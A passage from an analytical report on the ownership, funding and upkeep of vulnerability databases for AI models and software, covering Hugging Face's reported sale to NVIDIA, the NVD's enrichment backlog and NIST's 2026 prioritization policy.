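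Old entries also need attention. The top report on that page concerns Falcon-40b-instruct, a 2023 model that few developers would choose for a new product today, though the report may still help someone who maintains an old product that uses it. The note on AVID's older entries explains why they are there, but a reader would also want to know whether anybody still uses the model and whether its successor gets the same test result.

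### When a database changes hands

Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, and by late 2024 the acquired company's staff were helping to lead the AI working group for the CWE catalogue. Cisco's article about this work ends by promoting its product, AI Defense, and doesn't mention the AI Risk Database. One article is weak evidence that Cisco has lost interest in the database, but the old reports on the database's front page and its legal pages from 2023 also suggest this. The CWE work may well turn out to be more useful, since the catalogue doesn't depend on one company's plans.

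Palo Alto Networks now owns Protect AI and therefore controls Insights DB. The company still refers paying customers to the database, so it has a reason to keep the scans going, but that doesn't guarantee the full results will stay free for everyone else.

Hugging Face itself may also soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive announced that the company had agreed to buy the hub for $12,930,300,000 (Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

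Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer and that building on the site won't require NVIDIA hardware. The promises don't cover who decides which security warnings appear on a model's page. NVIDIA publishes its own models and has argued that most flaws blamed on models are in the surrounding software. After the sale, it would control the pages where users see warnings about its own models and its competitors' models.

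There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to hide warnings, and it could afford to improve them. But most people see Protect AI's findings on Hugging Face rather than in Insights DB, so a new owner of Hugging Face could cut the database's audience by choosing another scanner. Outside scanner providers could reduce this risk by publishing their full results on their own sites, including any warnings that Hugging Face removes.

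### What government funding did for the NVD

Public funding is not a sure remedy for databases whose owners lose interest. The US government has run the NVD since 2005, yet the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes how the service fell behind.

CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the NVD's funding, but didn't renew that support in 2024. NIST also relied almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment, under a contract reserved for small businesses. A larger company bought the contractor in 2021, making it ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped.

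The official in charge of the division didn't want to ask for more money because of other priorities. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new analysts didn't finish training until November. NIST had publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. It had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

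The Office of Inspector General also found that NIST and CISA ran overlapping enrichment programmes, used the same contractor and duplicated work at least 21,000 times. It questioned the value of NIST's severity scores. When pairs of its own specialists scored 69 flaws, they produced the same detailed rating only eight times. NIST replied that its analysts get months of training and that it double-checks every score.

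CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST's defenders blame budget cuts, and that security practitioners say the government is doing little to help. Losing half its funding would damage almost any programme, but money alone probably wouldn't have prevented the gap, because NIST had known about the contract problem for a year and a half and had no strategic plan for the NVD.

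CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE to run the CVE programme ran out in April 2025, and CISA extended it for 11 months, The Record reported. The two have since renegotiated it. According to sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the programme now appears to have a protected place in CISA's budget. The programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", CSO Online adds.

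CISA argues against handing the CVE programme to private owners because companies have conflicts of interest. This applies at least as well to databases of AI models, since security vendors own two of the largest. But public ownership leaves a database dependent on government funding, and one agency's decision removed half of the NVD's. CISA is also considering more varied sources of money for the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. A model database could reasonably take money from hubs and large AI companies, with a board that none of them controls.

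Such a database might not cost much if it covered only widely used models. If the NVD's 2025 budget was about the same as in 2023, roughly $7.6 million, each enriched record cost about $180. At that price, a record for every model on Hugging Face would cost around $590 million, but records for the 10,000 most popular would cost $1.8 million. These figures are rough because the NVD's budget also pays for other work, and testing a model for a backdoor could cost far more than adding detail to a software record.

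### Enrichment since April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Although NIST had enriched 45% more records in 2025 than in any previous year, it couldn't keep up with submissions.

NIST now prioritizes enriching entries for flaws that could do widespread harm, including those attackers are already exploiting. Other flaws still appear in the National Vulnerability Database, but NIST sets no date for enriching them. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular entry. NIST has also set aside the backlog from before March 2026, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a CVE Numbering Authority has already supplied one.

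Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, followed the 13,441 records published in the first two months of the new policy:

| What happened | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NIST analysed the record | 6,759 | 50% |
| NIST selected it but hadn't analysed it yet | 1,583 | 12% |
| NIST didn't schedule it | 5,099 | 38% |

Bos's company sells enrichment data and benefits from any doubt about the NVD, but the counts come from public records that others can check. The counts cover all software, and AI libraries may do better or worse. Trend Micro counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025. If a similar number appeared in a year and the NVD handled them at the same rates as CVEs overall, it would leave about 800 unscheduled and another 250 still waiting.

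For a flaw in a library such as Diffusers or transformers, the effect depends on which scanner a developer uses. An unscheduled record has no product name from NIST, so a tool that relies on those names could miss the flaw. Dependabot uses GitHub's own advisories, which identify Python packages by name, so its users are less affected. Mistakes may also last longer. For example, the version range in the record for the 2026 transformers flaw is apparently too broad, and an analyst might have corrected it.

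In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, in a request with 30 questions and replies due by 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). Most of the attention is on using AI and automation to process records faster. A more important question for people who use downloaded models is whether the current identifiers and product names are good enough, one of the topics listed in ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). NIST's present naming scheme fits models poorly, so accepting package URLs and file hashes would help even without further automation.

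CISA followed on 22 September with a framework for improving the CVE programme's governance, participating organisations, technical systems and record content. Possible measures include the share of records that meet a quality standard and how often records need correcting after publication, but the framework sets no targets or deadlines for them. Better records would help, especially as one forecast puts the total for 2026 at 96,000, more than twice the number NIST enriched in 2025. But none of the measures that Mascellino describes would count problems that never get a record.
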